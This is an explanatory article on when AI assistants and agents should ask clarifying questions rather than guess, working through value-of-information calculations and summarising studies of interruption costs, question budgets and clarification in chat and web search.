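# How the cost of being asked a question differs between users and settings of AI assistants

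## When asking is worth it, and why the answer differs

Some AI assistants reply in a chat window while the user waits. Others, called agents, work more independently on long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company database, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Users give both kinds requests in ordinary language, and these nearly always leave something out. The assistant can guess what is missing, or it can ask a clarifying question to find out what the user wants, either before or during the task. A wrong guess wastes work, but a question has an interruption cost, which is the whole burden it places on the user and the work, including reading, answering, delay and annoyance.

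Suppose a user asks an assistant to "Summarise last quarter's sales for the team." At a company whose financial year starts in February, "last quarter" could mean the calendar quarter or the financial one. The assistant infers from the context that the user probably means the calendar quarter, with a 20% chance of being wrong. Whether it should ask depends on facts that aren't in the request.

### The rule, and two cases

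The simplest rule is to ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of the question. This assumes that the answer eliminates the chance of a wrong guess.

In a chat, the summary is a paragraph. If it covers the wrong quarter, the user notices, types a correction and gets a new paragraph within about a minute. With a 20% chance of a wrong guess, the user loses about 12 seconds on average. Reading and answering a question takes half a minute, more than twice as long, so the assistant should guess.

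Suppose the same sentence goes to an agent that will spend three hours pulling figures from several systems, reconciling them and building a slide deck. If it picks the wrong quarter, it has to repeat the whole run. The expected loss is 20% of 180 minutes, or 36 minutes, so a one-minute question at the start is well worth asking.

The assistant is equally unsure in both cases, but the agent needs to be surer before it proceeds without asking. In the chat, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 50%, while for the agent the threshold is about 0.6%.

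This arithmetic is simplified because it counts a minute of the agent's running time as equal to a minute of the user's attention. Someone who runs the agent overnight loses little if it has to start again. Even so, asking is still worthwhile as long as a minute of lost running time is worth more to the user than one thirty-sixth of a minute of attention.

### Value of information

Most answers don't settle everything, and most tasks have more than two readings. The general form of the rule replaces "chance of error times loss" with the value of information: how much better the expected result becomes if the assistant learns the answer before acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to decision theory of the 1960s, to Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 textbook and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. In their notation, b is the assistant's current set of probabilities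 over what the user might want, and V(b) is the expected worth of the best action available under b. For a question q with possible answers y,

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b after hearing y) − V(b),

and the assistant asks only if VoI(q) − c is positive, where c is the cost of the question. The sales example drops out as a special case. Guessing has an expected worth of minus 36 minutes, acting on a reliable answer has an expected worth of zero, and the difference is the 36 minutes already worked out.

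A question is worth nothing if every possible answer would lead the assistant to do the same thing, no matter how uncertain the assistant is about the answer.

Research on when software should interrupt people with a question is older than language models. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) includes the principle that a system unsure of a user's goal should be able to ask, "considering the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly." His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft Research add-on for the Outlook email program. LookOut read each message as the user opened it, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

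Horvitz gave each of these options two utilities, one for when the user has the goal and one for when the user doesn't. The expected utility of an option is then a straight line in the probability p. For acting it is

p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted),

and the lines for silence and for asking have the same form. Where the lines cross, they mark two thresholds: below the first the system stays quiet, between the two it asks, above the second it acts.

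Suppose, for illustration, that acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0 if not, silence is worth 0.4 and 1 in those two cases, and asking is worth 0.8 and 0.7. The system should then ask when p, the probability that the user wants the action, is between about 43% and 78%. If the user is busier, so that any question is worth 0.1 less, the range narrows to about 57–67%. If questions are worth another 0.1 less, the system should never ask. It should stay silent when p is below 62.5% and act when p is above that.

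Horvitz expected the other utilities to shift too. He expected an unwanted action to be worse when the user is concentrating deeply on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. Hurry lowers the threshold because it makes a missed chance to help worse. LookOut let users set either the utilities or the thresholds directly. Horvitz presented a design with a working prototype, but reported no test of it against a simpler rule.

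### What happened when language models applied the rule

Dong and colleagues turned the formula into a procedure for language models that needs no extra training. The model writes down probabilities for what the user might want and considers several closed questions (yes/no or multiple choice). For each question, it estimates how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the probabilities. It then asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the cost, or acts without asking if no question's value exceeds its cost.

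They tried this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash in four domains. Two were versions of Twenty Questions. In one, the model had to guess which of 100 animals was the answer, and a correct guess earned 1 point. In the other, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases from real doctor–patient conversations, and a correct diagnosis earned 10. In the third domain, the model was given five of a user's past flight choices and had to predict the next. The fourth was a simulated web shop, with details removed from the shopping requests. In the rival methods, the model asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, asked when it judged a question necessary, or asked until its stated confidence passed a threshold.

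Dong and colleagues report that their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but they count some narrow losses as matches. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, the rule scored 14.14 on the two guessing games combined, against 14.40 for simply asking 20 questions. These totals work out as ten animal games plus one diagnosis. In the web shop, at a cost of 0.05, the rule scored 0.52 and asking nothing scored 0.54.

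The most informative result is a sweep over costs, using Gemini-2.5-Flash on the combined guessing games:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best rival | Which rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Confidence threshold |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Confidence threshold |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Five fixed questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Confidence threshold |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | No questions |

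The rule comes out ahead when questions are a small burden on the user and falls behind when the burden is large. In the last row, it does worse than asking nothing. This should not happen on average if the rule values its questions correctly, because it can always choose to ask nothing. The model was therefore probably overestimating the benefit of its questions, which fits the paper's separate finding that the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated for the medical cases. This also made the rule least reliable for the users who most mind being asked.

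Stating a higher cost for questions does not guarantee that a model will ask fewer. When the cost rose from 0.01 to 0.05, Gemini-2.5-Flash went from an average of 8.5 questions to 4.2 in the animal game, while GPT-4.1 only went from 11.8 to 11.5.

The researchers chose all of these costs themselves and describe no human participants. Their cost model is linear, with a total cost of T times c for T questions. The tenth question therefore adds as much as the first, and a question counts the same whether the user is in the middle of a presentation or has nothing to do. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations, where they call the linear model a first approximation and note that the rule would work with any other cost function.

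Other papers use different cost functions. More than twenty years earlier, Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid a particular disruption in a particular state, such as a phone call during concentrated solo work. Their system estimated the user's current state from computer activity, calendar, camera and microphone, and averaged the dollar amounts according to that estimate. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) based a message's cost on its length. The cost is zero up to a word budget, then rises steadily to a maximum of 1 at twice the budget, with separate budgets for what the user reads and what the user writes.

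Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the rule counts only better results, not reduced uncertainty in itself. On ambiguous factual questions, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty got about as many answers right with GPT-5.4-mini, but asked the user 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, where the agent had to respect a user's unstated preferences, their method did about as well as always asking, with roughly one-eleventh of the questions. In both tests, language models simulated the users. Human annotators checked the simulation on the factual questions and agreed with it on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

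### What changes with the user and what changes with the setting

The terms of the rule don't all vary for the same reason. The effort of answering depends largely on the user. A sales manager can answer "the financial quarter" in a few seconds, while a new hire who is only passing the request along may have to ask a colleague first.

That new hire may also get it wrong, and the value of asking falls quickly as answers become less reliable. Suppose the new hire names the right quarter 90% of the time, whichever quarter that is. Following the answer cuts the assistant's chance of error from 20% to 10%, so the question is worth 18 minutes instead of 36. At 80% the question is worth nothing, because the assistant's own guess was already that accurate.

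Users also differ in whether they can spot a wrong guess. If the user glances at the agent's first table after ten minutes and sees the wrong dates, the loss is ten minutes and the expected loss is two, so the one-minute question is still worth asking, but only barely. Someone who can't tell the two sets of figures apart won't catch the mistake early and may send the wrong ones to the team, which could waste much more than three hours.

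Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included this possibility in their comparison by adding to the value of acting now what the assistant would learn from a correction, minus the cost to the user of making it. They ran each method twice on the factual questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, once with the assistant's first answer final and once with the simulated user free to correct it. When corrections were possible, their method asked fewer questions, and its combined total of questions and corrections also fell. That total rose for every other method. A first draft can replace a question when the user is there to read it and knows enough to correct it.

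Most of the remaining difference depends on the setting. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, treats clarification in chat as easy and expected. For long agent runs, it takes into account the user's switch of attention, the stalled work, and the trust lost when the agent asks too many questions. Whether the user is present matters a great deal in these runs. If the question about the quarter sits unread for an hour, the delay alone exceeds the 36 minutes that the answer was worth.

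The loss also depends on which detail is missing. Pu and colleagues deleted details from 13 office tasks to make 233 incomplete versions, then ran agents on each several times. In 146 versions the agents failed every time. In 54 the outcome varied from run to run. In 15 the agents worked out the missing detail and succeeded every time, so a question would have burdened the user for no benefit. The other 18 had turned into different, valid tasks. The researchers picked details that looked important, so ordinary requests probably contain a larger share of harmless gaps.

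### Clarifying questions and permission requests

An agent may also make a permission request, which asks whether it can go ahead with a particular action, such as deleting a file or running a command. In the sales example, "Which quarter do you mean?" is a clarifying question and "May I run this query on the finance database?" is a permission request. Both are interruptions, the general term for any request for input after the user has given the task.

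Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes permission requests from clarifying questions in its developer documentation. Both pause the work until the user replies, however long that takes. For a permission request, the user can approve, change or refuse the action, and can save an approval as a rule so that matching actions go through without a prompt. Clarifying questions are multiple choice, and one to four can be asked at a time.

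Permission requests can also go to something other than the user. On most plans, Anthropic's coding agent now sends each action to a classifier, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and the agent returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A classifier can assess whether a database query is dangerous, but it can't determine which quarter the sales team meant unless somebody wrote it down. A company can therefore remove nearly all of its permission requests and still have to work out when to ask clarifying questions, and a count of interruptions that combines the two is a poor measure of either.

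## What a question costs the person who is asked

In the sales example, each question counted as a single amount of time, half a minute in a chat or a minute when it came from an agent. That amount covers several burdens, which don't all rise and fall together.

The most obvious cost of a question is the effort of reading and answering it. The user has to work out what the assistant is asking, find the answer and type it, and the time this takes can be measured directly. A question also has a switching cost, the time and effort of leaving one's current activity to deal with the question and then returning to it. Researchers time the return, or compare how long a piece of work takes with and without interruptions, excluding the time spent on the interruptions themselves.

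Annoyance includes stress, frustration and the impression that the software is inconsiderate. Researchers can't see it in logs, so they ask people to rate it, often on a version of the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire about how demanding a task felt.

Answering questions can also make people less attentive to later ones. Someone who has answered six trivial questions may skim the seventh, even if it matters. Researchers could measure this by asking some users an important question early and others the same question late, then comparing how carefully they answer it.

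### Getting back to work

In a laboratory, people often need only a second or two to resume their work after an interruption. *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2006) measured this as resumption lag, the time between closing an interrupting window and taking the first visible action in the original task.

Twelve people edited short videos, planned routes on a map and corrected documents. Twice during each task, an experimenter watching their screen remotely sent a window that covered their work. The window described shares the participant supposedly owned and included a line of news about the company, and the participant had to choose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Answering took about 20 seconds. The experimenter interrupted only at boundaries between subtasks, for example after the last edit to a video and before saving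 it.

The typical lag before people resumed the task was about 1.5 seconds and the longest was about 19 seconds, converted from logarithms. People resumed sooner when they had just finished a major stage of the task, when they had little to keep in mind, and when the next step was easy. These properties explained about a quarter of the variation in the lag.

Iqbal and Bailey then used the same properties to predict the lag for twelve other people doing two new tasks, making a collage and designing an electronic form. Lags averaged 0.46 seconds when they had predicted a short lag, 1.0 for medium and 1.7 for long. Individual predictions were much rougher, with the model putting 53% of lags in the right class, compared with a third by guessing.

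All of this is small compared with the 20 seconds that answering took, but it probably understates what happens in an office. The experimenters told participants to resume as quickly as possible, and they stopped timing at the first click or keystroke, even if the person needed longer to remember what they had been doing. They also never interrupted in the middle of a subtask. Iqbal and Bailey, summarising earlier experiments, report that people interrupted at random moments can take up to 30% longer to resume and make up to twice as many errors as people interrupted at boundaries between subtasks.

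### Faster work, more stress

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found that interruptions made people work faster. Their 48 participants, most of them German university students, played a human resources manager who had to answer 12 emails quickly, correctly and politely. Each participant did this three times with different emails, once without interruptions and twice while a "supervisor" contacted them every two minutes, by phone for some and by instant message for others. The supervisor asked about personnel matters in one interrupted round and about unrelated things in the other, such as the number of hot dogs needed for a company party.

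| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The times in the table leave out the time spent on the supervisor's questions. The supervisor asked one every two minutes, so each participant answered about ten per round. If each question took only about 15 seconds, that would cancel the time saved.

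Errors and politeness did not change. Mark and colleagues think that people who expect to lose time to interruptions speed up and write less to compensate. They add that people may still be delayed after each interruption and then make up the time by working faster. That would reconcile their result with the lags Iqbal and Bailey timed.

Stress ratings rose by about a third after only about 20 minutes of interrupted work, an increase that a company tracking only speed and errors would have missed. The experiment was too short to show whether people get used to the interruptions or become more stressed over time.

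Questions on the same topic as the emails were no less disruptive than unrelated ones. This is a little surprising, because office workers in an earlier field study by Mark had said that interruptions related to their current work helped them.

People who scored high on openness to new experiences finished interrupted work sooner, and so, unexpectedly, did people with a strong need for structure. But the two traits explained only 14% of the variation in time, so a personality test would be a poor way to decide how many questions to ask someone.

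### The moment of interruption

Studies of interruptions have found both harms and benefits, and Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effects of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, names timing as one reason the results conflict. Timing has a large effect on annoyance. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to mark where one step ended and the next began. They then used the points on which people agreed to predict good and bad moments to interrupt.

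Sixteen other people then corrected documents, watched and summarised news clips, and searched for academic publications. A full-screen window showed them the opening of a news story, and they had to pick its title from three options. The window appeared at a predicted good moment, a predicted bad moment, a random moment or not at all. In the document task, a good moment came just after a correction and a bad one during typing. With the news clips, the good moment came after the participant wrote the summary and the bad one while the clip was playing.

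Annoyance was 56% higher at bad moments than at good ones, and frustration was 49% higher. Participants also rated the software as 43% more respectful of their task when its timing was good. Random timing produced 43% more annoyance than good timing, but with only 16 participants that difference was not statistically significant.

Timing had no detectable effect on resumption lag. However, the software logged events only to the second, which is too coarse to detect differences of the size that Iqbal and Bailey later found.

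### What carries over to an assistant's question

None of these interruptions helped the participants with their own work. Picking a title for a news story doesn't improve the document someone is correcting. Answering a clarifying question can improve the user's result, so people may resent a useful question less than these ratings suggest. The ratings may be a fair guide to how much people resent a question the assistant could have answered itself.

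The participants also always had their own work to return to. A user waiting for a reply in a chat doesn't, so most of the switching cost disappears. That cost remains for a user who has handed a job to an agent and started something else. If the agent asks "Calendar quarter or financial quarter?" two hours into the job, the user also has to remember what the job was before answering. The experiments left out this difficulty, because their questions about news stories and shares came with everything needed to answer them.

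The experimenters also required an immediate answer, whereas real users can often leave a question until a convenient point. This spares them interruptions at the worst moments but may leave the agent idle.

The findings on timing apply most directly to a person who is busy with something else. Finishing a paragraph before reading a question should help whether the question is about a news story or a sales report. The findings on stress are less certain to apply, because few agents ask a question every two minutes.

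### Putting a price on each question

Seconds and stress ratings don't add up to the single cost that the ask-or-guess rule needs. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, calculate one from the content of each question:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is a score from 0 to 20 for how easy the question is to read and answer, and v is a score from 0 to 10 for how worthwhile it is. Every question therefore costs 1, plus up to 1 for reading effort and up to 1 for being avoidable. The cost of a conversation is the sum of the costs of its questions.

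A language model assigns both scores. The score r depends on whether the message makes clear what the agent needs, sticks to one request, avoids jargon and is short. A high v requires the answer to be missing from the conversation, unavailable through the agent's tools, necessary for the task and something the user can supply. The model's input includes the conversation up to the question, but not the user's reply or the outcome.

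Suppose the judge gives "Which quarter do you mean?" a score of 18 for readability and 9 for value. The question then costs 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. If an agent with access to the sales database asks "What were the total sales in March?", the question is just as easy to read, but its value score might be 1, in which case it costs 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.0.

Zhang and colleagues set these weights before collecting any human judgments, so they did not tune the formula to people's reactions. They did check the judge against two annotators, who compared 80 pairs of questions for readability and 80 for value. The judge agreed with the annotators 90% of the time on both measures, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

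The fixed charge of 1 has to include the switching cost. Like Dong and colleagues' linear cost, it doesn't account for what the user is doing or how many questions came before. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the three older experiments measured whether people pay less attention to later questions.

### Does the price match what people find tiring?

To find out, Zhang and colleagues had two other professional annotators read 120 pairs of complete conversations. In each pair, the same model worked on the same task under different rules for asking questions. The number of questions differed in 60 pairs. In the other 60, the number was equal, the conversations were similar in length, and the costs differed by at least half a unit.

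In the pairs with equal numbers of questions, the annotators found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring in 75% of their answers, excluding ties (95% confidence interval about 65% to 85%). In the pairs with unequal numbers, they found the conversation with more questions more tiring in only 62.5% of answers.

Nearly all of the agreement came from the value score, which alone matched the annotators' overall judgment in 74% of answers. Reading effort and the number of words in the questions each matched 57% alone, which is not clearly better than chance. Pointless questions therefore seem to tire people more than long ones do. But the paired conversations differed little in reading effort, so the study was unlikely to detect its influence.

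The judgments of two annotators reading transcripts are weak evidence of what users feel. The annotators didn't have to stop their own work, look anything up or live with the result, and a language model played the customer in every conversation they read.

### What a limit on questions saves and loses

Zhang and colleagues used their cost measure to test interruption budgets, fixed limits on the number of questions an assistant may ask in one task. Eight language models worked through 382 tasks in retail, airline and telecom support and in an online shop. A simulated user, played by GPT-5.5, opened with a vague request and gave details only when asked. Once a model had used up its budget, the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and its user) blocked further optional questions and instructed the model to continue with the information it had.

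Reward in the table below is the average task score out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Reward | Total reward kept | Gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 1 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| None | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |

The share of total reward overstates how well question budgets work. Agents earn 35.4 points without asking any optional questions, so no budget can reduce those points. Asking adds 14 points, and an agent limited to one question loses about half of them.

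The averages also combine tasks with very different results. In the online shop, one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, because a single message can ask about several requirements, such as size, colour and price. In the three support domains, it kept 20% to 35%. A limit of three questions raised the cost in the shop by 10%. The models asked more there than they did with no limit, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, which stated the limit.

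The savings also depend on what counts as a question. Zhang and colleagues exempted every exchange that the company's policy required, such as identity checks and confirmations before a booking. Agents with no limit made about 3.4 of these requests per conversation, compared with 2.8 optional questions. If each exempt request costs one unit, the savings shrink from 36–73% to 17–38%.

Softer measures were less effective than a hard limit at reducing the cost. Telling the models to ask sparingly cut it by 16%. An adaptation of Dong and colleagues' value-of-information rule increased it by 4%, but the adaptation scored questions by how much they reduced uncertainty, so this did not test the original method.

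Budgets also helped less in a separate test on research questions, where simulated users held up to 20 hidden clues and revealed them gradually. Budgets of one to eight questions reduced the cost by only 16% and lowered reward by 3.1 points.

Real customers may volunteer more information than these simulated ones, misunderstand a question, or give up. When Zhang and colleagues reran some of the support tasks with the benchmarks' original instructions for simulated users, the cost of unlimited asking fell by 47% for OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and by 24% for its older GPT-4.1. Budgets still reduced the cost, but Zhang and colleagues say nobody knows which version of the simulated customer is more realistic.

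### Turning tolerance into a number

Whether a budget is worthwhile depends on the user's interruption tolerance, meaning how much interruption cost the user will accept for a given improvement in the result. Zhang and colleagues express this with a single number, λ (lambda):

utility = reward − λ × cost

Reward runs from 0 to 1 here, so a λ of 0.02 means the user would give up 2% of the maximum reward to avoid one unit of cost. A user with a higher λ tolerates less cost.

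With no limit, an average conversation costs 4.42 units. A limit of three reduces this to 2.84, which saves 1.58 units but loses 2.8 points. That is about 1.8 points per unit, or a λ of 0.018. The same calculation gives 0.018 for a limit of two and 0.022 for a limit of one. The break-even value is therefore about 0.02, and only users with a higher λ are better off with a limit.

Two hypothetical users would each lose 50 minutes if the task failed. The first is waiting in a chat and would give up half a minute to avoid one unit of question cost. If reward is the chance of success, her λ is 0.5/50, or 0.01. The second is concentrating on something else and would give up two and a half minutes to avoid one unit, so his λ is 2.5/50, or 0.05.

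For the user in the chat, unlimited asking has a utility of 49.4 − 4.4 = 45.0 points. A limit of one question lowers the average cost to about 1.2 units, but it also lowers the utility to 42.3 − 1.2 = 41.1 points, so she should let the agent ask without a limit. For the busy user, the utility is 49.4 − 22.1 = 27.3 points with unlimited asking and 42.3 − 6.0 = 36.3 points with a limit of one question, so he should have the limit.

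He is also close to preferring no questions at all, which would give him 35.4 points. Under a limit of one, agents gain 5.8 points per unit of cost compared with not asking, so a user with a λ above 0.058 would do better with an agent that asks no optional questions. Zhang and colleagues did not optimise their agents to work without questions, and an agent optimised for that would lower the threshold.

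They did not estimate λ for any real person either, and used 0.03 as an illustration where they needed a single value. For a real user, λ would have to account for everything the fixed charge of 1 leaves out, including what the user is doing at the time. The same person could have a λ of 0.01 in a chat and 0.05 an hour later.

### Reviewing questions before the user sees them

A budget limits how many questions an agent asks, but it doesn't help the agent choose which ones to ask. The annotators objected mainly to questions that weren't worth asking, so the obvious improvement is to remove those. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a method they call memory-guided review.

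Whenever the agent drafts an optional question, a second call to the same model checks it against a memory. The memory holds the user's request and replies word for word, a running summary of the task, and links to the evidence behind the summary. The second call can approve the question, replace it with a clearer one, or block it if the answer is already in the memory or available through a tool. The memory keeps user replies separate from facts the agent has looked up, so that the agent doesn't mistake "a larger size is in stock" for "the customer wants a larger size."

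With the same budget, review lowered the attention cost by 13% and reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions the judge had scored 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those scored 8 or above. Reward did not detectably differ from that under a budget that took the same amount of users' attention. Most of the reduction in attention cost therefore came from asking fewer questions, with a modest improvement in which questions remained. When Zhang and colleagues also counted the exchanges that policy required, the reduction fell to 4.5%.

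The memory matters more than the review. Without the memory, the reviewing call blocked good and bad questions at about the same rate. In the telecom tasks, GPT-6-Astra often asked again which phone line the customer meant. The rate of these repeats was 36% with review but no memory, 18% when the reviewing call was given more of the recent conversation, and 1% when the user's answers were stored in memory.

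In the online shop, the method backfired because the reviewing call treated options on the product page as if they were the shopper's preferences. For example, it blocked a question about which waist size the shopper wanted because the page listed the available sizes. As a result, 27% of conversations had no question, compared with 11% under a plain budget. Zhang and colleagues then required a specific reason for every block, and reward in the shop rose by 5.2 points in a test with three models. When they tried the same rule on retail support during development, it appeared to reduce reward.

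Review also adds about 1.8 model calls and eight seconds per conversation, a delay the user may notice in a live chat.

### Why some models gain more from a question

Zhang and colleagues define asking efficiency as the extra reward an agent gains by asking questions, divided by the attention cost of those questions. With no limit on questions, GPT-6-Astra gained 7.8 points per unit of attention cost and xAI's Grok-4.6 gained 7.3. None of the other six models exceeded 3.3.

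Models that ask more don't necessarily gain more. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 optional questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. General ability doesn't explain the differences either. Grok-4.3 had the second-highest score without asking, but ranked sixth in efficiency.

Part of the explanation is that some models ask better questions. In the retail tasks, the judge rated the value of GPT-6-Astra's questions at 8.9 out of 10 on average and GPT-4.1's at 5.8. In telecom, the averages were much closer, at 7.3 and 6.7, but the gains were still far apart. Even a good question doesn't help if the model can't complete the task once it knows what the user wants, and GPT-6-Astra probably made much better use of the answers.

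The telecom comparison makes GPT-6-Astra look somewhat better than it should, because the model also sent about 12 exempt messages per conversation, which a customer has to read and act on. The judge is another possible source of bias. It is an OpenAI model, and Zhang and colleagues found that it slightly favoured OpenAI models when scoring readability.

The best question limit therefore depends on the model as well as the user. At a λ of 0.03, GPT-6-Astra did best with three questions, Grok-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B with two, and the other five models with one. Choosing the limit separately for each model added only 0.9 points of utility over setting it at two for all of them.

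## Questions while the user is present: chat and live assistance

A user waiting in a chat has almost no switching cost, so the main burden of a question is the extra turn it adds to the conversation. Correcting a wrong guess adds a turn too. But asking adds that turn for every user, while guessing adds it only when the guess is wrong. In that case the user also loses the time spent on the wrong answer. If a turn takes t seconds, a wrong answer wastes w seconds and the guess is wrong with probability p, asking saves time only when

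t < p(t + w), or p > t / (t + w).

In the earlier example of a sales summary in a chat, t and w are both half a minute, so the threshold is 50%. If a turn takes 15 seconds and a wrong one-line answer wastes 5 seconds, the threshold is 75%. An assistant that picks the likelier of two readings is wrong at most half the time, so it should never ask when the threshold is that high. With the same 15-second turn, if the answer takes five minutes to read and the user notices the mistake only at the end, the threshold drops to about 5%.

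### Ways to answer without asking

An assistant can state an assumption and answer based on it, answer several readings at once, or answer first and offer a follow-up. How well these approaches work depends mostly on the length of the answer. For example, "What's the time difference between London and Georgia?" and "Plan a week in Georgia for my family" have the same ambiguity, because Georgia is both a US state and a country.

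If a user asks for the time difference between London and Georgia, the assistant can reply that Atlanta is five hours behind London. A user travelling to Tbilisi will see the mistake at once. It is better to give the time difference for both places, which takes a few more seconds to read and needs no reply. A follow-up such as "Did you mean the country?" adds little to either answer.

The travel plan is harder. If it opens with "Assuming you mean the US state," a user who meant the country can stop reading after ten seconds, and the threshold for asking is 60%. If the user only discovers the assumption from a hotel in Savannah on the third day, they have already wasted several minutes. The assistant therefore has to state its assumption before the long part of the answer.

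Covering both readings would take two full itineraries. The request also leaves out the budget, the children's ages and whether the family will have a car. If each of these three details had just two possibilities, covering every combination under both readings would take 16 itineraries.

Answering first works if the first answer is short. The assistant could outline each day in one line, then ask about the budget and the children. The user gets something useful straight away and can see from the outline why the questions matter.

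### When a question is still better

A long answer is much more likely to be wrong when several details are missing. If the assistant has to guess four independent details and is 80% sure of each, it has only a 41% chance of getting them all right. Suppose the user could answer four questions in one message in 40 seconds, and a plan with a mistake in it would waste five minutes. Asking saves time on average if the chance of a mistake is above about 13%, and here it is 59%.

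Listing the four assumptions at the top of the plan does about as well. If everyone spends ten seconds reading the list and 59% spend another 40 seconds correcting it, the average time per user is about 34 seconds. But this only works if the user reads the list before the plan.

Some private facts have no sensible default. An assistant can't guess a family's budget from the word "Georgia," and it can't list an answer for every possible amount. Asking for such a fact can be worthwhile even when the assistant's answer will be short. For example, someone who asks how much of a medicine to give a child needs a dose for that child's weight, and may act on a wrong dose before noticing what the assistant assumed.

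The user may also not know which facts matter. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Towards Better Health Conversations* about people trying to find the cause of their symptoms. Patients may not think to mention details that doctors have learned to ask for.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) generally treat asking as the response that gives users the most control, though they name guessing and offering a range of information as alternatives. They also acknowledge that some users would rather have an immediate answer based on assumptions. Every request in their test of clarifying questions lacks crucial information, so it covers the cases where asking is most likely to help. A model that learned to ask as often in ordinary chat would ask too many questions.

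### Clarifying questions in web search

Search engines are a useful comparison because they can show a question above the results and let the user ignore it. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Asking Clarifying Questions* with 89 people recruited online, who completed 241 search sessions on an imitation of Microsoft's Bing. One group saw only search results, while the other also saw a panel with a multiple-choice question. Clicking an answer added it to the query and reran the search.

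The researchers wrote questions of three quality levels and kept those whose ratings pilot users agreed with. For someone planning a trip to Bellevue, Washington, a high-quality question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?" with five places to choose from. A mid-quality question was whether the user meant Bellevue, Nebraska, and a low-quality one was what the user wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York.

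Participants clicked on 63% of the high-quality questions, 66% of the mid-quality ones and 26% of the low-quality ones. The table shows how their sessions went. The two rows for questions at every search share some sessions, because one session could include questions of different quality.

| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1–5) | Session length (seconds) | Correct results found | Correct results per minute |
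|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 67 | 1.86 | 1.7 |
| At every search, including low-quality | 3.17 | 102 | 2.30 | 1.3 |
| At every search, including high-quality | 3.32 | 109 | 2.47 | 1.4 |
| Only low-quality | 3.00 | 69 | 2.17 | 1.9 |
| Only mid-quality | 3.63 | 56 | 1.58 | 1.7 |
| Only high-quality | 3.65 | 90 | 2.96 | 2.0 |

People who saw only high-quality questions found 59% more correct results than people who saw none, and took 34% longer. People who saw questions at every search took even longer and found fewer correct results per minute. Zou and colleagues conclude that a search engine should hide questions of doubtful quality. However, they mark none of the differences in satisfaction, time or correct results as statistically significant, so these differences support that advice only weakly.

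*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), a larger study also led by Zou, reports that high-quality questions improved both search performance and satisfaction, while low- and mid-quality questions were harmful. The two studies differ on mid-quality questions, which were associated with fairly high satisfaction in the table. Both found that an irrelevant question is worse than none.

A bad question may also reduce the benefit of the next one. When a high-quality question followed a low-quality one, participants spent 18 seconds on the results page and saved 0.8 results on average. When it followed another high-quality question, they spent 31 seconds and saved 1.5. Zou and colleagues tested these figures only against the group with no questions, so the difference between them is only suggestive. There is little other evidence on whether poor questions make people less attentive later.

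To choose which questions to show, they trained a small language model to predict whether a user would click. It was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 50.6% for a rule that never showed a question. Accuracy fell to 51.7% without data on how long the user's mouse had hovered over earlier questions, so the predictions depended largely on how the user had reacted to those questions. But Zamani and others warn in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) that clicks don't fully capture satisfaction, because other parts of a results page may already have given users what they needed.

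### Studies of chat assistants

In a chat, an assistant often asks its question instead of answering, so the user can't skip to the results. People seem to accept this when the subject matters to them. Sayres and colleagues at Google interviewed ten people as they discussed their own symptoms with two versions of an assistant. One answered immediately, and the other asked four to ten questions first. Participants valued the questions despite waiting several more turns for an answer.

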